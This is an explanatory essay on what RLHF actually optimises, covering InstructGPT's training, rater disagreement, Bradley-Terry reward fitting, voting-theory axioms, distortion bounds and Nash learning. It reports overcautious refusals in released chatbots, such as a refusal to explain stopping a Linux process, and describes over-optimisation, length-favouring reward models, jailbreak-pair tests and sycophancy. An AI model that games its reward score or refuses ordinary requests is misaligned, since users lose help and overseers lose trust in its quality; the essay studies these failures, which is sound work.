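# What reinforcement learning from human preferences optimises, and which objectives it can hide behind instruction following

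## How following instructions became a preference score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several of a language model's answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those choices and gives any answer a single score. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. The technique became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022.

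Developers wanted something like it because a language model that has only had its first training, on internet text, has only learned to continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model at this stage, given the input "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produces George W. Bush's name, then rambles about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model that went through RLHF and other later training, produces two sentences about Bush and stops.

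RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert divides the later training into three parts. The first is imitation of example answers, which teaches the question-and-answer format. The second is training on preferences, mainly through RLHF, and he says it mostly shapes style. The third is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify. Preference training relies on people's choices because the qualities it targets are hard to write down as a rule.

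### One prompt, two answers, five targets

Suppose a baker types, "In at most 30 words, tell me why bread dough has to rise twice." One answer reads, "The first rise develops flavour and lets gluten form. Shaping then presses out much of the gas, so the dough needs a second rise to regain volume before baking." This answer is 29 words long and plain in tone. Another answer is friendly and informative but runs to about 150 words, five times the limit. It opens with praise for the question, uses bold headings, adds a tip about pressing the dough with a finger and closes with an offer to write out a recipe.

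The short answer is better when judged by the literal instruction. A 30-word limit is a verifiable instruction because a program can check whether an answer meets it. From here on, "instruction following" means doing what a prompt asks, including meeting explicit constraints such as length or format.

Helpfulness is how far an answer serves the user's intention, which the prompt may not fully state. Suppose the baker set the word limit because she is filling in a printed recipe card with room for two lines, but she didn't mention the card in her prompt. An answer of 32 words would exceed the limit but probably still fit the card, while "For a better texture" would meet the limit and be close to useless.

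Her interest can also differ from her intention. Her question rests on a false premise, because many breads rise only once. Neither answer tells her this, though she might be better off learning it than getting a neat line for her card.

A rater, who may be paid or an ordinary user, then chooses between answers or grades them. The rater doesn't know about the recipe card. A careful rater counts the words and picks the short answer, but a tired one may pick the long answer because it looks as though more work went into it. Either way, the result is recorded as a comparison, which contains the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, but not the reason for it.

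The fifth target is the preference score, a single number that a reward model gives to any answer to any prompt. The score estimates which answer raters would choose, based on comparisons that mostly involved other prompts. If long, well-laid-out answers often won those comparisons, the 150 words about dough may get the higher score even where a careful rater would have rejected them.

Reinforcement learning optimises only this fifth quantity, the preference score. It improves the other four only to the extent that they correlate with the score. If bold headings raise the score, training makes them more common, although nobody asked for them. An unstated objective is any property that raises the score although nobody named it as an aim of training.

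The five targets agree much of the time. Gibberish and answers about the wrong topic fail on all of them. This agreement is a large part of why the method works, and also why it can be hard to tell from a good result which target a model has been trained towards.

### The three steps of InstructGPT

Researchers first developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games, and later used it to train models that summarise text. OpenAI extended it to instructions in general with InstructGPT, a family of models built from its earlier model GPT-3. OpenAI made these models the default on its paid service for developers in January 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in three steps, which are still the standard way to explain RLHF.

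The prompts came mostly from customers trying out an earlier version of InstructGPT in a web interface. For the first version, the team had its contractors write prompts, because people seldom gave GPT-3 prompts phrased as instructions. Over 96% of the prompts were in English. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or answers to questions. That mix partly justifies the use of preferences, because no program can tell whether a short story about a bear at the beach is any good. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company's announcement, gives much the same reason, that simple automatic metrics do not fully capture such complex and subjective aims.

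**Demonstrations.** OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing those who did well on a screening test. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. After the first pass through the data, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not trained on, but further passes raised both its preference score and the ratings people gave it. The team therefore trained it for 16 passes and used the preference score to select the final version, even though imitation does not require such a score.

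For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so this was an efficient way to collect comparisons. The team then trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) so that the gap between two answers' scores would predict the odds of a rater preferring one to the other. The next section gives the formula.

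Raters were told to infer what the user meant, skip prompts where the task was very unclear, and consider truthfulness and possible harm. Following the prompt's wording was one consideration among these, but only about 26% of the prompts in the comparison data included an explicit constraint other than a safety one. For the rest, raters had no word limit or format to check and had to judge by the task and their general impression of quality.

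The last step, reinforcement learning, used about 31,000 customer prompts and no human judgements. The language model being trained is called the policy, and is treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. Each episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one score.

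Without a constraint, this loop can go wrong because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those in its training data. A policy that moves far enough from those answers may produce text that scores well without being good. Training past the point where a higher preference score still means a better answer is called over-optimisation. To limit it, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the policy's answer probabilities move away from those of the reference model, which is the model before preference training, here the one from the demonstration step. A weight, β, sets the strength of the penalty. A later section covers the full training objective.

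Developers can repeat the second and third steps by collecting comparisons of the latest policy's answers, training a new reward model on them, and then training the policy again. But most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between answers from models trained by imitation, so the reward model had less data on the kind of answer that reinforcement learning later produced.

### How reliable the choices were

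The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another on 72.6 ± 1.5% of comparisons. A held-out group from the same vendors, hired without a screening test and not used for training data, agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. The researchers called these rates quite high given the difficulty of the task. They reasonably compared them with earlier work on summaries, in which researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

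The training raters disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, and to save money the team collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons. A recorded choice could therefore reflect a quality of the answer or just the taste of the contractor who labelled it, and the record doesn't show which.

The reward model did about as well as one could expect from such data. In one experiment, the researchers split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters from the training groups with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6 ± 0.9%. So most of what the models learned carried over to new raters, at least those hired in the same way.

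### What counted as success

The paper's title refers to training models to follow instructions, but the main metric was how often raters preferred one model's answers to another's. In the announcement, OpenAI substitutes preference for instruction following when it says it tests how well the answers follow instructions "by having labelers compare" them with GPT-3's.

In 85 ± 3% of comparisons, raters preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 at the same size. The figure was 71 ± 4% when GPT-3 also got an introductory text with examples to put it into an instruction-following mode. Raters preferred even the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full-size GPT-3. To find the introductory text, two of the researchers competed, each spending an hour with GPT-3, and the winning text was the one that brought GPT-3 the highest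 preference score. This was fair to GPT-3, since its text was chosen by the same measure used to compare the models, but it also shows how far the preference score had already become the working definition of a good answer.

Ouyang and colleagues did measure instruction following separately. For each answer, raters filled in yes-or-no items, including whether it failed to follow the correct instruction and whether it satisfied a constraint in the prompt, such as a two-paragraph limit. These were reported as "Attempts correct instruction" and "Follows explicit constraints", and InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on both. On tasks where the answer should draw only on the supplied text, InstructGPT made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

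These separate measurements are the best evidence in the paper that preference training improved instruction following itself, and they deserve more attention than they usually get beside the 85%. They show that InstructGPT did more than learn to please. But they are averages over many answers, so they don't show how often the answer that won a comparison was the one that broke the constraint. Both rates can rise while the baker still gets her 150 words. The researchers found that performance fell when a prompt combined several explicit constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, or when it fixed the number of sentences in a summary. They also saw the models hedge on simple questions, which they attributed in part to their own guidance to raters (a later section returns to this).

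FLAN and T0 are collections of public language tasks, each rewritten with an instruction, and most of the tasks have answers that are easy to mark. The team trained GPT-3 on each collection. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 model 79 ± 4% of the time. Both models also did worse than a model trained only to imitate the contractors' demonstrations. Training on instructions with checkable answers did not carry over well to customers' requests. This supports training on preferences, because a developer who rewarded only what a program could check in 2022 would have built a worse product.

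### Whose preferences

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the method aligns a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. They then trace the influences one by one.

The contractors were paid to make these choices, and most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, so the data also reflected the researchers' preferences. Customers supplied the prompts, and a customer may want something different from what its users want. The paper's example is a company that wants a model to maximise the time people spend on its platform. The customers were not representative of any wider group, since for most of the project they came from a waiting list that began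 with OpenAI employees.

One item on this list directly affects instruction following. The raters had not written the prompts and could not see where an answer would be used. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater might therefore read a prompt differently from how the user meant it. In the dough example, a rater would have only the one-sentence prompt and could not see the baker's two-line card.

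The team addressed the worry about a narrow group by using held-out raters, who preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the contractors who had supplied the training data. This is decent evidence that the models had not just learned the quirks of 40 individuals. It is much weaker evidence of what users prefer, because the new raters did the same paid job, through the same vendors, with the same lack of context.

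### Three quantities treated as one

Training a model this way produces three kinds of measurement. Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose. The training score is the average preference score of the policy's answers, which rises during reinforcement learning. Downstream quality is how well the finished model performs in use or on other tests. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, argue that practitioners treat the three as equivalent, and so take an accurate reward model and a rising training score as proof of a better model. They call this problem objective mismatch.

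The idea comes from a branch of reinforcement learning in which a program learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, then uses those predictions to plan. A more accurate predictor does not guarantee better performance, because accuracy is averaged over all the data and the task may depend on a small part of it. In RLHF, the reward model takes the place of the predictor.

Accuracy can mislead because two equally accurate reward models can train policies that behave differently. Suppose two models each pick the rater's choice in 75% of held-out comparisons. The first makes its errors more or less at random, while the second makes nearly all of its errors on pairs where the longer answer was the worse one. When a policy trains against the first, the errors partly cancel out. When it trains against the second, its answers get longer and longer because added length reliably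 raises the score. The training score would look healthy in both runs. Real reward models make enough errors for this to happen, as Lambert and Calandra put their usual maximum accuracy at 60 to 75%.

During reinforcement learning, the InstructGPT models got worse at several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, while raters continued to prefer their answers. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training on internet text, without making raters like the answers any less. Increasing the KL penalty instead lowered the preference score considerably and never fully restored performance on the two tests the team used to evaluate it.

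The other example is a change in the instructions to raters. The researchers told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data. For the final evaluation, the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, explaining that this was what they really cared about. So the reward model learned from choices made under different priorities from those used to judge the finished model, although both sets of judgements were called preferences.

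*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper with no new experiments. Its evidence consists of known faults in released models, such as the Llama 2 chat model's refusal to explain how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program) and ChatGPT's wordiness and hedging. The faults are real, but these examples alone don't establish their causes. The refusal could equally come from a reward model that measures danger crudely, from a reward model that accurately fits the choices of overcautious raters, or from the demonstrations used in training before any preference score. The argument is stronger as a warning against inferring downstream quality from the training score without checking than as a diagnosis of particular failures.

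*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of answers optimised against it. Researchers cannot look up the true human value of an answer, so the experiments used an artificial reward model as the standard for judging both the accuracy of other reward models and the quality of the optimised answers. The experiments optimised answers with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, a simpler procedure that draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Accuracy alone did not adequately predict the final quality. The artificial standard is a limitation because it is more consistent than 40 contractors, but it is hard to see why noisier judges would make accuracy a better guide.

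Some later methods drop the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), leaves the preference score implicit in the policy's probabilities, which closes the gap between reward model and policy. Lambert and Calandra point out that this still leaves open which comparisons to use and how to evaluate the finished model. The remedies they propose mostly concern measurement. They suggest testing reward models for consistency, calibration and robustness to adversarial input, instead of relying on agreement with held-out choices, and studying how closely training scores correlate with later evaluations. They also concede that the mismatch may come from the lack of any formal objective for human preferences, in which case a better reward model would still have no agreed standard to match.

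## What a score fitted to comparisons keeps and loses

A reward model turns choices into numbers by means of a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r(A) is the preference score of A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%.

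Training runs the formula backwards, from choices to scores. Each comparison contributes a loss, a measure of how badly the current scores fit the choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one, and large when it scores much lower. The training algorithm adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over all comparisons.

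Suppose 60% of raters choose A and 40% choose B. If g is the gap r(A) − r(B), the average loss is −0.6 log σ(g) − 0.4 log σ(−g). Its slope is σ(g) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) = 0.6, at a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A wider gap would fit the majority's choices better but the minority's much worse. At a gap of 2, the average loss is 0.93, compared with 0.67 at the minimum. A split of 90 to 10 gives a gap of about 2.2. If everyone chooses A, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so developers need to penalise large scores or end training early to keep the scores finite.

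Training against the score can turn even a small gap, such as 0.41, into a large change in behaviour, as the next section explains. The training data also seldom shows a split directly. When most comparisons have only one label, as in InstructGPT, the reward model has to learn a split such as 60 to 40 from comparisons of similar answers across many prompts.

### What the choices leave open

Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to the bread prompt leaves every predicted probability the same. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the fitted scores are therefore unique only up to such a shift. Raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own shift. These shifts don't matter when a developer uses scores to choose among answers to one prompt. But if an answer about bread scores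 3 and an answer about income tax scores 1, the developer can't conclude that the bread answer is better.

The comparisons also don't show why one answer was preferred. If the longer answers in the data were usually more complete, a score that rises with length and a score that rises with completeness will fit about equally well. The two scores differ on answers that are long but empty, and the data may not contain any. In that case, the reward model could learn either score, depending on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, which is its tendency to settle on one well-fitting function over another.

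In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity of this kind remains when data are unlimited. They studied programs that act over many steps rather than models that answer prompts, but their results on comparisons also bear on another gap in the record, the strength of a preference. Noisy choices can contain more information about this strength than perfect ones. If people always choose the better option, however small the difference, their choices reveal only the order of the options. If people make more mistakes when options are close, and the mistakes follow the logistic formula, their choices also reveal how far apart the options are.

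That bonus depends on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress, and on seeing the same pair many times. It also depends on whether the noise comes from raters' mistakes or from disagreement among them. A 60 to 40 split gives a fitted gap of 0.41 whether a hundred raters all find A slightly better and often slip, or sixty firmly prefer A and forty firmly prefer B.

### A slight majority and a large stake

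Suppose that 60% of raters find A better by 1 unit of benefit, and 40% find B better by 10 units. If each rater picks the answer that is better for them, A wins 60% of comparisons and its fitted score is 0.41 higher than B's. But B's average benefit is higher by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units. If the majority instead gained 10 units from A and the minority gained 1 from B, raters would make the same choices, but A's average benefit would be 5.6 units higher. The two populations produce identical data, so no method of fitting the data can distinguish them.

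Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a similar hypothetical case. A company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. When asked whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, most prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This saves richer students a little reading, but poorer ones may not find out how they could afford college. Better fitting methods cannot rule out such cases, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any deterministic method that learns scores from choices like these will, for some population, rank options wrongly by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

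They also prove that the fitted score does order answers by average benefit if individual raters depart from the average at random, independently for each answer and with the same spread for all answers, and a mild further condition holds. Random variation of this kind is a fair description of tired or careless raters, whose slips affect all answers alike, but a poor one of a divided public, because a low income changes the value of only the answers that mention grants.

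The example with 1 and 10 units depends on the majority reliably noticing a benefit of one unit. Suppose instead that each rater chooses with logistic noise, with one unit of benefit counting as one unit of score. The 60% who benefit from A would then pick it only 73% of the time, while the 40% who benefit from B would almost always pick B. A would win just 44% of comparisons, so B would get the higher score. But this result depends on the majority being nearly indifferent. With stakes of 3 and 30 units, A would again win most comparisons, at 57%.

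Average benefit is also a problematic standard. Adding one person's benefit to another's requires a common scale, which comparisons don't supply, and Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The example shows only that the score measures roughly how often an answer wins, and that developers shouldn't read it as a measure of how much good an answer does.

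### How the pool of answers changes the order

How often an answer wins also depends on which answers it is compared with. Suppose the baker's prompt, with its limit of 30 words, gets three answers. A is short and keeps to the limit, B is friendly and runs to 150 words, and C is a padded copy of B with a mistake in it. Suppose also that 60% of raters care about the limit and rank the answers A, B, C, while the other 40% like a full answer and rank them B, C, A.

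When raters see only A and B, A wins 60% of the time and leads by 0.41. With C in the pool, and all three pairs equally common, the picture changes:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B (long) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C (long, padded) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

B now has the highest score, although A still beats both of the others by 60 to 40. The fitted scores imply that raters would pick B over A 58% of the time, which contradicts the comparisons used to fit them. No rater changed their mind about A and B. B scores higher because it wins every comparison with C, whereas A loses 40% of its comparisons with C.

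The reason is that the loss is lowest when each answer's predicted wins, added up over its opponents, equal its actual wins. For B, the predicted total of 0.58 + 0.82 equals the actual total of 0.40 + 1.00. The fitted scores match these totals even when they cannot match every individual pair, and an answer with a higher total gets a higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so the scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Their proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

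This result depends on sampling pairs uniformly. In the bread example, A returns to the top once comparisons of A with B make up more than half of the data. So whoever chooses which answers raters see also influences which answer scores highest. A team that mostly collects comparisons between long answers of mixed quality may end up with a reward model that scores a good long answer above a short one that most raters would choose, even though nobody meant to reward length.

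Raters could also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% claimed to like C better than B, the averages would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and the short answer would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is known for giving voters an incentive to do this. A contractor paid per comparison has little reason to try it, but an organised group of users who grade a public chatbot might have one.

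The score also loses information about strength of preference, because the Borda count records only what share of the pool an answer beats for each rater. A benefit of 10 units therefore counts for more than a benefit of 1 only if other answers in the pool fall between the two.

### One score for two sets of instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a choice but does not reach the reward model hidden context. The rater's income is one example and the rater's instructions are another. They tested the effect of instructions on HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. For half of these, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half the more harmless one. (A later section returns to datasets that conflict.)

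The team trained one reward model on the helpfulness half, one on the harmlessness half, and one on both. Each model then scored pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model gave the harmful answer the higher score in 52.4% of pairs, and the harmlessness model did so in 3.7%. But on ordinary prompts, the harmlessness model gave the higher score to the answer raters found more helpful only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. The model trained on both halves did so 68.2% of the time, and scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of the jailbreak pairs.

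This experiment measured reward models on fixed pairs and did not train a chatbot against the scores. Almost any compromise between the two aims would also fall between 3.7% and 52.4%, so the 25.1% alone is weak evidence against Borda counting in particular. The remedy the team tried, distributional preference learning, provides better evidence that the mixture lost something.

In this method, the reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In one version the distribution is a bell curve with mean m and spread s, and the probability that A beats B is

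Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that some raters love and others reject gets a wide curve. A second version spreads probability over a fixed grid of scores. In the bell-curve version, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the mixture. The grid version showed the same drop at lower levels. Disagreement between the two sets of instructions thus shows up without anyone recording which rater had which instructions.

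The researchers ranked answers by the score that only 1% of each answer's distribution falls below. One jailbreak prompt asked for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful answer had a higher mean score but a wider distribution, so the safe answer ranked higher by this measure. Across all the jailbreak pairs, this ranking cut the rate of harmful preferences to 13.4% in the grid version and 20.3% in the bell-curve version, with helpfulness accuracy of 66.2% and 66.4% respectively.

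All of that gain came from the cautious ranking. When the team ranked answers by their mean scores, the two new models did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary one, at 32.1% and 30.5%. The cautious ranking has a drawback outside jailbreaks, because it penalises any answer that divides raters and so may rank a blunt joke that most people enjoy below a bland one that nobody minds.

### What voting theory adds

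In social choice theory, economists and political theorists study rules for combining many people's rankings into one. They often judge a rule by axioms, which are minimal conditions any reasonable rule should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these to reward models. Pareto optimality requires the rule to rank one answer above another if everyone prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, whenever such a ranking exists and the reward model can express it.

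In the bread example, the fitted score violates the majority axiom, since a majority supports the order A, B, C on every pair but the score puts B first. The unanimity axiom holds if the reward model can give each answer any score, because the Borda count never ranks an answer above one that everybody prefers. Real reward models lack that freedom because they compute scores from features of the text. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest such case, a linear score, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They proved that fitting a linear score with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with a broad class of similar losses, can violate both axioms, even when every rater supplies a complete ranking.

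The counterexample has two groups of raters who disagree about answers that are far apart in the feature space, and a near-copy of one answer that every rater considers slightly better than the original. The weights that best fit the large disagreements happen to score the near-copy below the original. The raters' unanimous preference for the near-copy contributes too little to the loss to change the weights, because the two answers are almost identical.

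Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that a more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve this. The failure can still occur with polynomial scores of any fixed degree, and with small neural networks of any fixed width from two units up, if their parameters are bounded. More flexible models need larger counterexamples, though. For polynomials, the counterexample needs 4 answers at degree 1 and 112 at degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that linear scores respect unanimity under suitable assumptions, when the compared answers differ in all directions equally and by equal amounts. No real dataset meets this condition, but the result suggests that the choice of comparisons matters at least as much as the size of the model.

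These theorems show that violations can happen, but not how often. Ge and colleagues call their results theoretical and say they did not set out to outperform existing methods. Hollender and Kraiczy observe that unanimity is unlikely with many human raters. They find the axiom more relevant when the "voters" are a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A violation would then mean that an answer that is worse on every principle gets the higher score. For human raters, the failure on majorities is more worrying than the failure on unanimity, because it can happen without unusual geometry or any limit on the reward model.

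Ge and colleagues offer a rule that satisfies both axioms. It ranks answers by how many others each beats by majority, as far as a linear score can express that order, and never reverses a unanimous preference. But it requires the majority winner of every pair, and in practice each rater supplies only a few comparisons. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a workable algorithm for linear scores that violates both axioms less often than the Bradley-Terry fit on synthetic and real data. The paper leaves open how to run it efficiently on large sets of answers.

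Gölz and colleagues ask how much average benefit a method can lose. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. They assume one prompt, unlimited comparisons and utilities between 0 and 1. The probability that a user picks one answer over another is the logistic function of k times the difference between that user's utilities for the two answers, so a larger k means users pick what they prefer more reliably. At k = 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time, and picks the better of two answers that differ by 0.2 about 73% of the time.

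If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)), which is about 2.5 at k = 5. The proof uses a small minority who value one answer at 1 and a majority who get a tiny benefit from each of the others, balanced so that every pair of answers splits 50 to 50. Because every pair splits evenly, the comparisons can't show that the minority's answer does far more good on average than the rest.

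RLHF's worst-case distortion is higher than this minimum. With no limit on how far the policy moves from the reference model, it is at least about k when k is large, which is twice the minimum. In this case it never exceeds the square of the minimum, which is about 6.4 at k = 5. With a limit on that distance, the worst case grows exponentially with k, and it has no bound if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion in this analysis.

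The exponential case resembles the bread example. Most comparisons involve a popular answer c, but the reference model almost never gives c, so the policy cannot move far towards it. The policy is effectively choosing between a, which helps the majority a little, and b, which helps only a tiny minority. But the scores of a and b reflect how each did against c, and b scores slightly higher because the minority consistently chose it over c. The policy therefore moves to b, even though a does far more good on average.

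That construction needs comparison data very unlike the reference model's own answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the loss can be so severe when the two match. InstructGPT's comparisons came mostly from imitation-trained models similar to its reference model, so it was closer to the open case than to the case where severe loss is proven. The warning applies more strongly to teams that train on comparisons collected from other models. It also applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by fitting the same formula to users' choices and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

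### Whether raters choose as the formula assumes

The bounds from Gölz and colleagues assume that each person chooses by the logistic formula, applied to what they value. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested a similar assumption in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using people who compared routes for a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost 1 point for each move and gained 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these rules first, so the researchers knew what each route was worth.

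When people without special training compared stretches of a route, they tended to judge by regret, which is how far the decisions along the route fall short of the best ones available. Reward models are usually fitted on the assumption that people prefer the stretch that collects more points. These criteria can conflict, as when a route picks up a coin while drifting away from the goal, which earns points but increases regret. A reward model fitted on the usual assumption would therefore have misrepresented these people's preferences.

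The researchers then tried to shift people's choices by showing them either each route's points or its regret. Choices followed the displayed measure more closely, with 39 to 43 people in each condition. Teaching people to work out the measure themselves had a similar effect, with 10 per condition. When those people moved to an unfamiliar task, the training on points still influenced their choices but the training on regret didn't, perhaps because regret is tiring to compute.

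Wording alone had weaker and less predictable effects. Compared with the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved choices slightly but significantly towards points, while asking which reflected better decision-making made no significant difference, with 9 people per condition. In a version of the game with random jumps, a question meant to direct attention to expected outcomes instead shifted choices significantly towards regret. The changes led to better learned reward functions in most conditions.

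These results come from small groups playing a simple game, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that training a language model mostly involves judging single answers, where the competing assumptions largely coincide. The interface plausibly still affects the preferences raters express. They cite earlier research in which people overrode their own judgement because they believed their choices would train a system. Getting raters to choose as the formula assumes makes their choices easier to fit, but the pooled data still won't show whether forty dissenting raters have a lot at stake or almost nothing.

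### Doing without a single score

Some patterns of preference cannot be represented by any set of scores. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. A beats B by two to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. No three numbers can reproduce that circle, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues against score-based training on the grounds that pooled preferences can be inconsistent even when each rater is consistent, as here. *REBEL* (2024), a paper on a reinforcement learning algorithm, argues that such circles become much more likely as the number of possible answers grows, and cites high disagreement among raters as a sign of this. However, raters can disagree a great deal without producing any circles.

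Nash learning replaces the score with a model that takes two answers and predicts how often people would pick each. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the training as a game between two policies that each propose an answer. The aim is a policy that wins at least half the time against any rival policy. In the circle above, that policy gives each answer a third of the time. In the bread example, it always gives the short answer A, which beats both others by 60 to 40, and adding C to the pool no longer changes that choice.

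Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user, about 2.5 at k = 5, with or without a limit on distance from the reference model. The policy must do at least as well in comparisons as every permitted rival, including the one that would do the most good. However, the method still does not capture strength of preference. In the example with stakes of 1 and 10 units, where raters reliably pick what is better for them, it chooses the majority's answer, A, just as the score does.

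The method is also harder to run and to inspect. The policy trains against an opponent that changes during training, and developers have no single score they could use to rank a thousand answers or look for what earns a high mark. When preferences go in circles, two users with the same prompt may get different answers by chance. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) offers a practical version, which keeps the policy near a slowly moving average of its past versions, and reports competitive results on artificial games and on language models. Competitive results are modest for a method with such a large advantage in the worst case, which fits the suspicion that the worst cases are uncommon.

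Personalised scores address disagreement more directly by giving each person or group a separate score. If the 60% who want A and the 40% who want B get different models, each group gets the answer it prefers, and nobody has to weigh one group's gains against the other's. But Gölz and colleagues see no hope of sorting people into groups and estimating a score for each when the records don't show who made which choice and each person makes only one. A developer would have to identify raters and collect many comparisons from each. Those comparisons would need to come from users themselves, because a paid rater's taste would be of little use in personalising answers for a baker who has never rated anything. Even then, some decisions affect people other than the user. For example, whether a chatbot should explain how to cut down a stop sign matters to everyone who drives past the sign.

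## What training against the score changes

A score gap of 0.41 records a 60 to 40 lean among raters, but a trained model doesn't simply give the two answers 60% and 40% of the time. How far it leans depends on the gap and on the price of departing from the reference model. For each prompt, reinforcement learning from human feedback tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

expected score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

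The policy π and the reference model π_ref give answer y with probabilities π(y) and π_ref(y), respectively. The expected score is the average preference score of the policy's answers. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

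Developers usually apply the penalty by subtracting β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) from the score of each answer the policy produces. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then raises the average penalised score.

### The ideal policy

If a policy could take any shape at all, the best one for this objective would be

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a short proof. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when π equals π*.

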